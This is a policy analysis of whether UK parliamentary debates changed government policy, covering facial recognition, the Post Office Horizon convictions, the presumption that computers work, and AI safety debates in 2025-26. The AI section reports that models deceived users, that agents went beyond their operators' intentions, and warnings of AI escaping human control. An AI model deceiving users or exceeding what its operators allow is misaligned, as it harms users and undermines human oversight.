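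Sir John Whittingdale, a former Conservative cabinet minister, secured the Westminster Hall debate. He was impressed by the limits his local force in Essex had set on its own use of facial recognition cameras, but worried that Parliament had set none. Other speakers went further, including the Liberal Democrat Bobby Dean, who wanted the police to stop using the technology immediately, according to Big Brother Watch's *MPs debate police use of facial recognition for the first time*.

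Dame Diana Johnson, the policing minister, conceded Whittingdale's main point. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition* (2024), she listed the data protection, equality and human rights laws that apply to the cameras, then agreed that "no one specific law gives the police the power" to use them. She promised meetings with regulators and civil society groups before the end of the year, but did not promise such a law. She also confirmed that the government was paying for new camera vans.

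A year later, on 4 December 2025, ministers opened a ten-week consultation on what a specific law should say, including which technologies and organisations it should cover and how serious a crime should be to justify using the technologies. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) said the law would let police use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale". In January 2026, while the consultation was open, ministers announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. No Act creating the new framework is known to have passed by early December 2026.

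The debate came at a good moment to influence policy because Labour had been in office for only four months and had not settled its view. Johnson had to give one in public. The Home Office's statement of December 2025 described a year of listening to all sides, which roughly matches the programme she announced to Whittingdale. When he asked about the subject again in 2025, she thanked him for the debate, in an answer he reproduces in *Live Facial Recognition*. Her thanks were a courtesy, but the exchange also shows how an MP can use a minister's promise as a reason to ask what happened next. After the debate, Privacy International urged the MPs who had spoken to follow up in this way, in *PI write to UK MPs following a debate in parliament*.

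Johnson's speech includes several other possible explanations. She had already begun talking to the police, and some senior officers had told her that the lack of a specific law made forces reluctant to use the cameras. She also mentioned a letter from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, calling for legislation; a critical report from a House of Lords committee; and an open letter from 65 MPs and peers demanding a ban. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, had called for a binding code of practice in 2019. Ministers who wanted more facial recognition therefore had their own reason to legislate, and plenty of advice to do so, before Whittingdale spoke.

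The courts had already done more to constrain the police than any debate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the cameras unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. Forces had to tighten their policies, and the College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022. In August 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission said that the Metropolitan Police's policy also breached human rights law. The Commission intervened in a case brought by Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had wrongly identified, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. That case was still before the High Court when the consultation opened. A new Act would protect police forces against such challenges, which gives ministers another motive to legislate that has little to do with the debate.

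The debate probably led the minister to commit publicly to consulting campaigners and regulators sooner, but it is hard to credit it with the decision to legislate. The proposed law would also not satisfy everyone who spoke. It could introduce the rules Whittingdale asked for but also lead to many more cameras, which Dean would not welcome.

### Horizon in the Commons

Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. When it showed money missing, the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran those branches responsible. More than 900 of them were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting, most after prosecutions by the Post Office itself.

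James Arbuthnot, a Conservative MP, took up the case of his constituent Jo Hamilton. She had called the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000 and followed the instructions she was given, but the shortfall doubled. It eventually passed £30,000, and she pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid the risk of prison for theft. Arbuthnot and other MPs first worked in private, persuading the Post Office to commission an independent investigation from the forensic accountants Second Sight, whose interim findings led to a mediation scheme.

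By December 2014 Arbuthnot believed that the Post Office was sabotaging that scheme. He applied for an adjournment debate for the first time in 28 years as an MP, and opened it in Westminster Hall on 17 December. Hansard's *Post Office Mediation Scheme* (2014) records that he wanted the Post Office to stop destroying documents and to let Second Sight brief MPs, and that he wanted the government to hold its own review. He also suggested investigations by a select committee and by the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send suspected miscarriages of justice back to the courts.

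The minister, Jo Swinson, defended the existing scheme by citing a letter from its chair, the retired judge Sir Anthony Hooper, who said that the Post Office had refused mediation in only two of the 24 cases recommended for it. Arbuthnot replied that his complaint was a different one, because he had heard that the Post Office was arguing in private to exclude 90 per cent of cases. Swinson said the discussions were confidential and added, "I cannot find out what is said in them". When the Labour MP Kevan Jones shouted at her to do something, she answered that the cases needed a thorough independent investigation and that the scheme already provided one. She ended her reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Post Office Mediation Scheme Debate* (2014), by promising to take away the points MPs had made.

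MPs also lacked the proof they needed. Arbuthnot conceded that nobody had yet found a major fault in the software, and said "the jury is still out". The Post Office had the technical records and did not have to show them to him. In January 2015 it sent out a rebuttal calling many of the MPs' statements incorrect or lacking in context (Post Office, 2015).

The business select committee, whose chair had come to the debate, quickly took up one of Arbuthnot's suggestions and held an evidence session on Horizon in February. An official briefing published by the Post Office Inquiry describes the session as a one-off. But in March the Post Office closed the working group that ran the mediation scheme. MPs debated Horizon again that June. Later in the year the new minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, asked the Post Office's incoming chairman to look into the matter, and the barrister he appointed recommended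 further work on the system. The Post Office dropped that work in 2016, after subpostmasters began to sue.

### What the courts and a television drama added

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a group action against the Post Office. A judge could make the Post Office disclose documents and answer questions, something a backbencher could not do. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The Post Office had settled the case days earlier for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs and the claimants' funders.

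After the ruling, MPs no longer had to argue that the computer system might be faulty, a question ministers had been able to leave to the Post Office. They could now demand an inquiry and proper compensation, both of which ministers could provide. In February 2020 Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, told the Commons that he would get to the bottom of the matter, and his government set up an inquiry that September. The inquiry gained the power to compel witnesses the following year, after the Court of Appeal had quashed 39 convictions. Backbenchers kept raising compensation. Leston-Bandeira and Thompson single out the Westminster Hall debates led by the Scottish National Party's Marion Fellows as an example of MPs pursuing a problem that affected constituencies across the UK, but they do not claim that those debates changed policy.

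Most convictions still stood when ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* in the first week of January 2024, as the courts had overturned fewer than 100. On 10 January the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to overturn the rest together, and Parliament passed it on 24 May. The main facts in the drama had been public for years, so ministers can't have learned much from it. But it angered millions of viewers in an election year, which made delay much more politically damaging.

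MPs had helped to prepare the solution that ministers adopted. In December 2023, before the drama was broadcast, the board advising ministers on Horizon compensation had recommended overturning all the convictions. Kevan Jones and Arbuthnot, by then a peer, both sat on the board. The drama explains the timing of the law better than its form, because without the board's advice ministers might have chosen something slower, such as more money for appeals.

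The 2014 debate failed in its immediate aim, since Swinson refused a new review and the Post Office ended the mediation scheme three months later. It is less clear that the debates sustained the campaign, because Bates had founded it in 2009, *Computer Weekly* and *Private Eye* kept reporting on the case, and the group action did not need Parliament's permission. MPs probably did their most useful work outside the debates, by pressing for Second Sight's investigation and later advising on compensation. But speaking in public committed Arbuthnot and Jones to the cause, and both were still pursuing it more than a decade later.

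### The presumption that computers work

Arbuthnot and Jones also wanted to change a rule of evidence that had made the prosecutions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000. The UK government explains that courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Post Office had itself argued for the repeal, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

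A defendant can rebut the presumption, but only by finding evidence of a fault. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the person who has to do this is often the one who knows least about the technology. Hamilton, who faced this problem, told the BBC that "they couldn't prove I did it, but I couldn't prove I didn't". The barrister Stephen Mason had been criticising the presumption since at least 2013, according to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*.

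The campaign to abolish the legal presumption that computers work correctly has taken place mainly in the House of Lords. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed an amendment in April 2024. The Conservative government objected that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence, an objection Kidron later quoted to ministers (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). She tried again in December, on the bill better known for the dispute over using copyright works to train AI, and the minister who answered her was a Labour peer who had signed the April amendment. Lord Arbuthnot remarked on "the perils of moving from opposition to government" (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

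In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence on the question, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. Kidron called this "a backward step", because the ministry had already spent years on the subject (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). The call closed that April, and ministers had announced no decision by February 2026.

Peers then turned to the Victims and Courts Bill. On 11 February 2026 the minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could put "an enormous obstacle" in a defendant's way. But she thought the proposed amendment would cover every text message and medical record, and could bring the courts to a standstill. Jones, now Lord Beamish, accused the government of "hiding behind consultation". He and the Conservative spokesman, Lord Sandhurst, warned Levitt that peers would pass the amendment at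 the next stage unless she offered something better, and she asked them to leave it with her (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

The Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti brought back a narrower version on 10 March. It would have ended the presumption but still allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Levitt still objected, saying that 90 per cent of criminal prosecutions use some computer evidence and that defence lawyers would demand proof whenever it helped their clients. In a rape case, for example, British police could not compel a foreign social media company to confirm that its system had been working. She also reported disagreement among respondents to the call for evidence, some of whom blamed the Horizon convictions mainly on prosecutors who had withheld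 information, rather than on the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026).

The 90 per cent figure probably overstates the difficulty, because Chakrabarti's clause would have let judges dismiss unreasonable challenges to routine material. Levitt had also sent Arbuthnot a letter describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, where, he observed, criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". The argument about withheld information is stronger, because defendants could have rebutted the presumption if the Post Office had disclosed what it knew about faults in Horizon. But requiring the Post Office to prove the system reliable would also have made those faults harder to hide.

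Chakrabarti could probably have won a vote on her clause. The Conservative and Liberal Democrat spokespeople both favoured removing the presumption, and minutes earlier peers from the two parties had together defeated the government by 216 to 170 on another amendment to the same bill. She instead withdrew the clause and accepted a promise of new court rules and guidance for prosecutors, saying "The devil will be in the detail" (Parallel Parliament, March transcript). Russell's research on amendments suggests that such deals can work, but winning a vote would have forced ministers to respond in the bill itself, which became law on 8 May (UK Parliament, 2026).

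The promised rules may not be able to do what the clause would have done. The committee of judges and lawyers that writes them met on 12 June with no item about computer evidence on its agenda. While discussing expert witnesses, it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026)). The presumption about computers also comes from the common law, so although new rules could give defendants a better chance to challenge a computer's output, abolishing the presumption would probably take an Act or a ruling by a senior court. No such change is known to have happened by early December 2026.

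Meanwhile, the Post Office was still defending convictions based on Capture, an accounting program it had used before Horizon. The 2024 Act does not cover those cases. Beamish told peers in March that there were probably fewer than 30 and that the Post Office was opposing the first to reach the Court of Appeal. Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that it was still opposing the appeal in June.

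### How long the changes took

| Subject | First main debate | Change in policy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP records, 2014 | March 2014, on the Care Bill | Collection postponed, 18 February 2014 | None: the change came first |
| GP records, 2021 | 24 June 2021 | Collection postponed, 8 June 2021 | None: the change came first |
| | | New safeguards, 19 July 2021 | 25 days |
| Live facial recognition | 13 November 2024 | Consultation on a new law, 4 December 2025 | Nearly 13 months |
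| Horizon convictions | 17 December 2014 | Act quashing them, 24 May 2024 | Nine years and five months |
| Presumption about computers | 24 April 2024, in the Lords | None known by early December 2026 | More than two and a half years so far |

A short delay between a debate and a policy change is poor evidence that the debate caused the change. Ministers changed policy fastest on GP data, where debates had the least influence, because doctors and patients could withhold the records. Subpostmasters had nothing the government needed, so they had to prove in court that Horizon was faulty and then wait for the public to take an interest.

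The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Action on Horizon came more than nine years after Arbuthnot's debate, but less than four and a half years after Fraser's ruling and under five months after the first episode of the drama. For facial recognition, the longest delay came before the debate, as police had been using the cameras for eight years by the time a minister had to explain to MPs which law allowed their use.

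## AI safety: debates, petitions and the government's position, 2025-26

MPs who want tighter control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have mostly had to argue about harms that haven't happened yet, whereas peers who wanted to end the presumption that computers work could point to hundreds of wrongful convictions. The MPs asked the government for an AI bill in December 2025, but the minister would not promise one. By the end of November 2026 the Prime Minister was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" and calling for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, but he still had not announced a bill on frontier AI.

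### Ninety minutes in Westminster Hall

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. It was on a Wednesday, so he had probably won the slot in the Speaker's ballot. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament (2025), he had prepared with help from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. People from another campaign group, ControlAI, were in the public gallery.

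Mohamed argued that AI companies were trying to build systems that outperform people at every intellectual task, and that some existing models had already deceived their users. If the government did not regulate in time, he said, it might never get AI back under control. He complained that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, relied on companies' goodwill. He asked for an AI bill with support from all parties, and suggested a select committee on AI.

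Twelve other backbenchers then had about three minutes each. Seven were Labour MPs and none was a Conservative. Several shared Mohamed's fears, but others talked about chatbots, scams, sexist bias in AI-generated pictures, or novelists whose books companies had used without permission. Luke Charters wanted pupils to be able to use AI in some exams. Mark Sewards had just shut down an AI version of himself that he had released to answer constituents' questions. He asked the government to give businesses room to experiment.

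Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, made the most detailed request for a law. She wanted a timetable for an AI bill, and asked whether it would require developers to submit frontier models for evaluation before release and to disclose safety information. Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, wanted a global ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until people could understand and control it. He suggested that the UK bring the United States and China together, as it had at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

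Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, replied that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use". Under this approach, equality law covers an AI system that decides who gets a job, with no need for a special law on AI. He welcomed remarks by the Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley, who had compared regulating AI as a technology to regulating a wheel rather than a car. He told Dodds that the government "do not speculate on legislation", and promised only to keep Parliament informed about the timing of any consultation. He answered Lake by listing existing work with allies, the G7 and the United Nations, but did not mention a prohibition. MPs then agreed without a vote that they had considered AI safety.

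Labour had already promised a law of this kind. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, reminded Narayan that its manifesto had offered "binding regulation" for the "most powerful AI models". In the study of petitions from 2017 to 2019, demands were far more likely to succeed if the governing party's manifesto supported them. Mohamed and Dodds had that advantage, but the government still didn't give them a date.

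One reason may be that the debate put little pressure on Narayan. Speakers asked for so many different things that he could satisfy some of them without a bill, and no Labour MP threatened to vote against the government. The official Opposition did not demand a strict law either. Spencer wanted ministers to be clear about their plans, but he warned against copying the European Union's AI rules and thought it naive to expect hostile states to obey international ones. Ministers moved faster on chatbots. In May 2026 Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, told MPs that the law now required chatbots to protect users from illegal content (Hansard, 2026).

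### Questions in the Lords

Peers raised the possibility of losing control of AI early in 2026. In a speech published by Westminster Brief, one of them cited a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that powerful AI might let individuals develop biological weapons that could kill millions. The peer also quoted the AI Security Institute's December 2025 report, which described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Ministers therefore had this warning from their own experts almost a year before the Prime Minister spoke about it.

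On 4 June Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, asked ministers how they assessed the case for an AI bill covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He used a question for short debate, which has no motion for peers to vote on. Lord Harper, also a Conservative, preferred to leave AI to existing regulators and opposed creating a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Harper had served in the government that set out this approach, which Labour had largely kept. Labour ministers could therefore resist a bill with arguments that some Conservatives shared.

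The Labour peer Lord Nagaraju later asked whether the Lords might try a regular slot for questions on AI, since the technology was developing quickly. The committee in charge of the House's procedures had no plans for one, according to the answer of 14 October in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so questions on AI will still compete with other subjects for time. The committee thought peers could already raise fast-moving subjects through oral and written questions.

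### Ministers' answers in autumn 2026

After Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026, his ministers said much more about the dangers of AI than Narayan had in December, but they kept turning down requests for new laws.

| Date | What Parliament had asked, or what had happened | What the government said |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | MPs asked for an AI bill | It does "not speculate on legislation" |
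| 7 September 2026 | AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend | Our ability to control AI must advance along with its capabilities |
| Mid-September | More than 70 MPs and peers backed a ban on superintelligence | A ban is not the right approach |
| 23 September | A select committee chair asked about AI regulation | The "full range of potential interventions" is under consideration |
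| 28 September | A peer asked about international rules for superintelligent AI | Existing regulators should deal with most AI |
| 12 October | Narayan had promised to keep the House informed about agents | It is planning for serious incidents and may strengthen a cyber-security bill |
| 30 November | Select committee chairs questioned Burnham | Countries should agree that humans must stay in control |

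By September Narayan had been promoted to Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. His written statement of 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), dealt with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. He told MPs that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported agents going beyond what their operators intended. He also cited the institute's tests, which showed that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024. At that rate, that length would have more than tripled in the nine months since Mohamed's debate.

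A week later the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel was seeking support for a private member's bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to back it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Without the government's help, the bill had little chance of becoming law.

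The letter also put less pressure on Burnham than Starmer had faced in January, when more than 60 Labour MPs asked him to ban social media for under-16s and his ministers were about to lose a vote on that ban in the Lords. Even if everyone who signed Sobel's letter had been an MP, they would have made up only about one in nine members of the Commons.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about it the week before, although he had published an article in *The Times*. His reference to the "full range" of interventions left more room for a new law than his refusal to speculate in December, but didn't commit him to one.

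Other ministers still gave the old answer. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, had asked whether the government was discussing international regulation of superintelligent AI with other countries. On 28 September Lord Wood of Anfield replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use and that the UK was sharing information on frontier models with its partners, but he did not propose an agreement. Yet Burnham later said he had promised that month to put AI at the top of the agenda for the G20, the group of large economies that the UK would lead in 2027, so a written answer can evidently lag behind the Prime Minister's own plans.

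MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted dedicated AI legislation. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, they called the law "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation. They were mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's chances of redress when AI harms them. They also objected that the large companies that build AI systems can pass legal liability to the often smaller organisations that use them.

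### The October statement

In his statement to MPs on 12 October about the government's response to more capable AI, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan said officials had used AI in two trials to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and would now extend the work. He said the government was also starting to plan how it would respond if AI agents caused serious harm, and would look into whether British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders check what developers say about their systems.

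Narayan said that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. But he said that ministers had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government so that the AI Security Institute could keep testing models before their release. They had succeeded, and the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. The need for such talks suggests that the institute still depended on good will, as Mohamed had complained ten months earlier.

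The part of the statement that could most easily lead to new law concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. Narayan said that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill so that operators of essential services would understand the risks of AI attacks and of losing control of AI. One possibility was a way to identify and report near misses. He promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians as well as technical experts. Ministers could lose votes on the bill in the Lords, so they had a reason to find out what peers wanted.

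### Ben Lake's debate

Dawn Butler, the Labour MP who had chaired the December debate, couldn't take sides in it as chair, but she did so on 10 November 2026 in an article, *It's Time the Law Caught Up With AI* (2026). On 19 November, Lake was due to open a debate in the Chamber, in time allotted by the Backbench Business Committee. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it that morning as the first Chamber debate on regulating advanced AI.

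Lake may have had an earlier chance to call for restrictions on advanced AI in the Commons. On 26 October, Mansfield (2026) wrote in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake would speak that evening. The House of Commons' *Order Paper for 26 October 2026* (2026) set aside the time until 7pm for a bill on unsafe cladding, so an evening debate would probably have been the day's adjournment debate. The November debate could be the first only if the October debate did not go ahead, or if adjournment debates don't count.

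According to Davies, Lake planned to ask the government to restrict the development of "runaway machine intelligence", introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems, and use the UK's G20 presidency to lead international co-operation on AI. The government had already accepted much of the last request. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and, as Davies noted before the debate, had called the UK "uniquely positioned" to broker co-operation. So the debate on 19 November can't have given Burnham the idea of using the G20. His announcement 11 days later included neither a ban nor binding rules for frontier AI.

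### AI petitions

Some recent AI petitions have been about the disclosure of AI training data, new data centres and autonomous weapons, which suggests that petitioners have mostly left superintelligence to MPs and campaign groups. The government replied to the petition for a ban on new AI data centres, and the Petitions Committee let that reply stand in November 2026.

These petitions may still matter to ministers responsible for copyright, planning or defence. But banning data centres would not show whether a model is safe, and companies could publish all their training data and still be unable to control their models. Even very large petitions on these subjects would do little to explain why Burnham started talking about keeping humans in control.

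### What Burnham announced on 30 November

The Liaison Committee of select committee chairs questioned Burnham on Monday 30 November. Byrne asked him about companies beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham said he wanted the day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

He offered four principles for other countries to discuss. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Finally, developers should build AI to do good and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) called the proposed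 agreement a "Manchester Compact" and said the UK would seek it during its G20 presidency.

| | Narayan, December 2025 | Burnham, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | AI must be safe for the public and businesses | "humans must always retain control over AI systems" |
| Commitments | Keep Parliament informed about any consultation | Seek a Manchester Compact, publish proposed standards, chair a Cabinet committee on AI |
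| Money | Almost £500 million to build up British AI | Another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber-defence |
| Law | Existing laws and regulators | No frontier AI bill; a cyber-security bill already before Parliament |

The language politicians used about AI changed most. In December 2025 Mohamed felt the need to say that losing control of AI was "not science fiction". Less than a year later the Prime Minister told select committee chairs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

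Burnham's commitments are firmer than anything Narayan offered, but many of them depend on other countries or on the AI companies. The government can set up a Cabinet committee and publish draft standards by itself, whereas the compact needs the agreement of other G20 countries. Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent, and offered them the AI Security Institute's help in evaluating their models. Byrne told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would accept the four principles. Burnham answered that some people in the AI world had told him that governments needed to intervene.

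The new £500 million came from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. It also pays for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement did not include a figure for testing frontier models. None of the MPs who spoke in the December 2025 debate had asked for more money for testing or cyber-defence, so ministers were not granting a request made there.

The legal change was much smaller than the change in language. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under cyber-security rules and make operators report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not require anyone to test a frontier model before releasing it. Burnham's office announced one amendment, a commitment to review whether the bill's rules should also cover government services. The amendment was narrower than the changes Narayan had raised in October and had more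 to do with a recent cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) than with AI agents. Ministers could still propose other amendments.

### The explanation Burnham gave

Burnham told the committee that his statement had come from conversations with the leading AI companies, the advice of the AI Security Institute, and conversations with other leaders. He did not mention a debate, a backbencher's bill or a committee's report. Byrne had just told him that the four principles echoed those in the report by Byrne's own committee, so Burnham could easily have shared the credit, but he thanked Byrne and went on to talk about the companies.

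Burnham had reason to prefer this explanation, because speaking to the heads of AI companies made him look better informed than giving in to Plaid Cymru would have. But other evidence supports much of his account. His office said that over the weekend before the hearing he had phoned or met Amodei and Sir Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, to ask what they were seeing in their own research.

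The institute's letter reached Burnham on Sunday 29 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read the committee a passage in which the two directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

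The letter arrived too late to be the whole explanation. Burnham could hardly have devised four principles, a Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 overnight, and he said he had taken "considerable advice" beforehand. The letter probably put what the institute had already been telling him into a form he could publish. The institute had already described a catastrophic loss of control, the letter's main warning, in its December 2025 report, but the danger now seemed to look closer. Burnham said that the prospect of AI building better AI without people had "come a lot closer in recent months".

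### Incidents and a new Prime Minister

The incidents of the summer of 2026 fit the timing of government policy better than any debate does. Narayan cited them on 7 September and again on 12 October, when he announced the plans for responding to harm by AI agents. The attack on the DWP came days before Burnham spoke, so it can't explain his plan for the G20, which dates from September, but it helps explain why he combined that plan with reviews of the government's own defences. He also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

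The effect of the change of Prime Minister is harder to separate from that of the incidents because both happened over the same summer. Burnham's government had an AI minister at the centre of government and an AI taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, that reported directly to Burnham. This made it easier for warnings to reach him. Yet in September his government rejected Sobel's ban and still relied on existing regulators, so the new leader did not immediately change policy. The UK would also have held the G20 presidency in 2027 under Starmer, who might have made a similar proposal after the same events.

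Warnings from people who had left AI companies probably influenced ministers partly through MPs. Before his November debate, Lake quoted a former Anthropic engineer who thought superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence within the decade. Burnham would have heard such warnings from the news anyway, but when MPs repeat them in Parliament, ministers have to respond in public.

The human rights committee's report seems to have had less influence. The committee wanted laws to protect people from discrimination and intrusion by AI systems already in use, while Burnham was mainly concerned about systems that might escape control. More openness from developers would help with both problems, but Burnham did not announce the dedicated legislation the committee wanted, and his four principles would not give workers redress for unfair treatment by an algorithm.

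### Did MPs prepare the ground?

Byrne's own committee is more likely to have influenced Burnham. It published *Guardrails for growth*, its report on AI safety, on 18 November, 12 days before Burnham appeared in front of the Liaison Committee. Byrne wrote afterwards that the report set out many of the principles that the Prime Minister "picked up". Burnham had time to borrow its wording for a speech, and he must have expected a question from Byrne. But the report can't have prompted his decision to take AI to the G20, which he made in September.

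The principles are also hard to trace to one source. In the December 2025 debate, Dodds had asked for independent evaluation and openness from companies, and Shockat Adam, an independent MP, had reminded Narayan that Rishi Sunak's government did not want to let companies "mark their own homework". When so many people already supported the same ideas, finding them in both a report and a speech doesn't show that one came from the other. An unusual detail would be better evidence, such as Burnham's suggestion that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which nobody proposed in the December debate.

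Those who think the debates mattered can argue that they influenced policy more gradually. By the time of the incidents, a group of MPs from several parties had been asking about loss of control for months, and more than 70 members of the two Houses had put their names to something much stronger than a compact. Burnham could therefore expect many MPs to welcome a warning that they might once have found eccentric. On this view, Mohamed, Lake and Sobel deserve some credit for making the subject respectable, even though ministers refused what they asked for. Leston-Bandeira's "drip-drip" account of petitions describes the same kind of influence.

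The other view is that the debates only followed the news. Mohamed opened his debate by citing an AI-driven cyber-attack from the previous month, and Lake had the rogue agents and the former Anthropic engineer's warning to discuss. Ministers and backbenchers were both reacting to AI companies' products, but ministers had better information because the AI Security Institute could test the models before their public release. If MPs had never debated AI safety, Burnham would still have had the institute's advice, the agent incidents, worried company leaders and a G20 presidency to plan.

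The dates support this second view for most of what Burnham announced. Narayan answered a debate in December 2025 without changing the government's position, and the government's language changed only after incidents over the summer. The comparison is imperfect because MPs had also become more insistent by the autumn. An internal briefing that advised Burnham to act because of what MPs were saying would be good evidence for the first view, but no such document is public.

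Parliament more clearly influenced when and where Burnham spoke. He had to answer questions from the Liaison Committee on 30 November, and he said it "felt right" to start the conversation there. The institute's letter reached him the day before, and he published it that afternoon. The government had likewise released its meningitis B report the day before a Petitions Committee hearing. In both cases the deadline was a committee hearing, where members can press a minister with follow-up questions, rather than a debate, which the minister ends with a speech.

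Peers may have a better opportunity than Mohamed or Lake did. If the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is still open to amendment, they can propose the rules on near misses that Narayan was considering in October and put them to a vote. Ministers would then have to persuade peers to drop the amendment, offer a concession or risk defeat.
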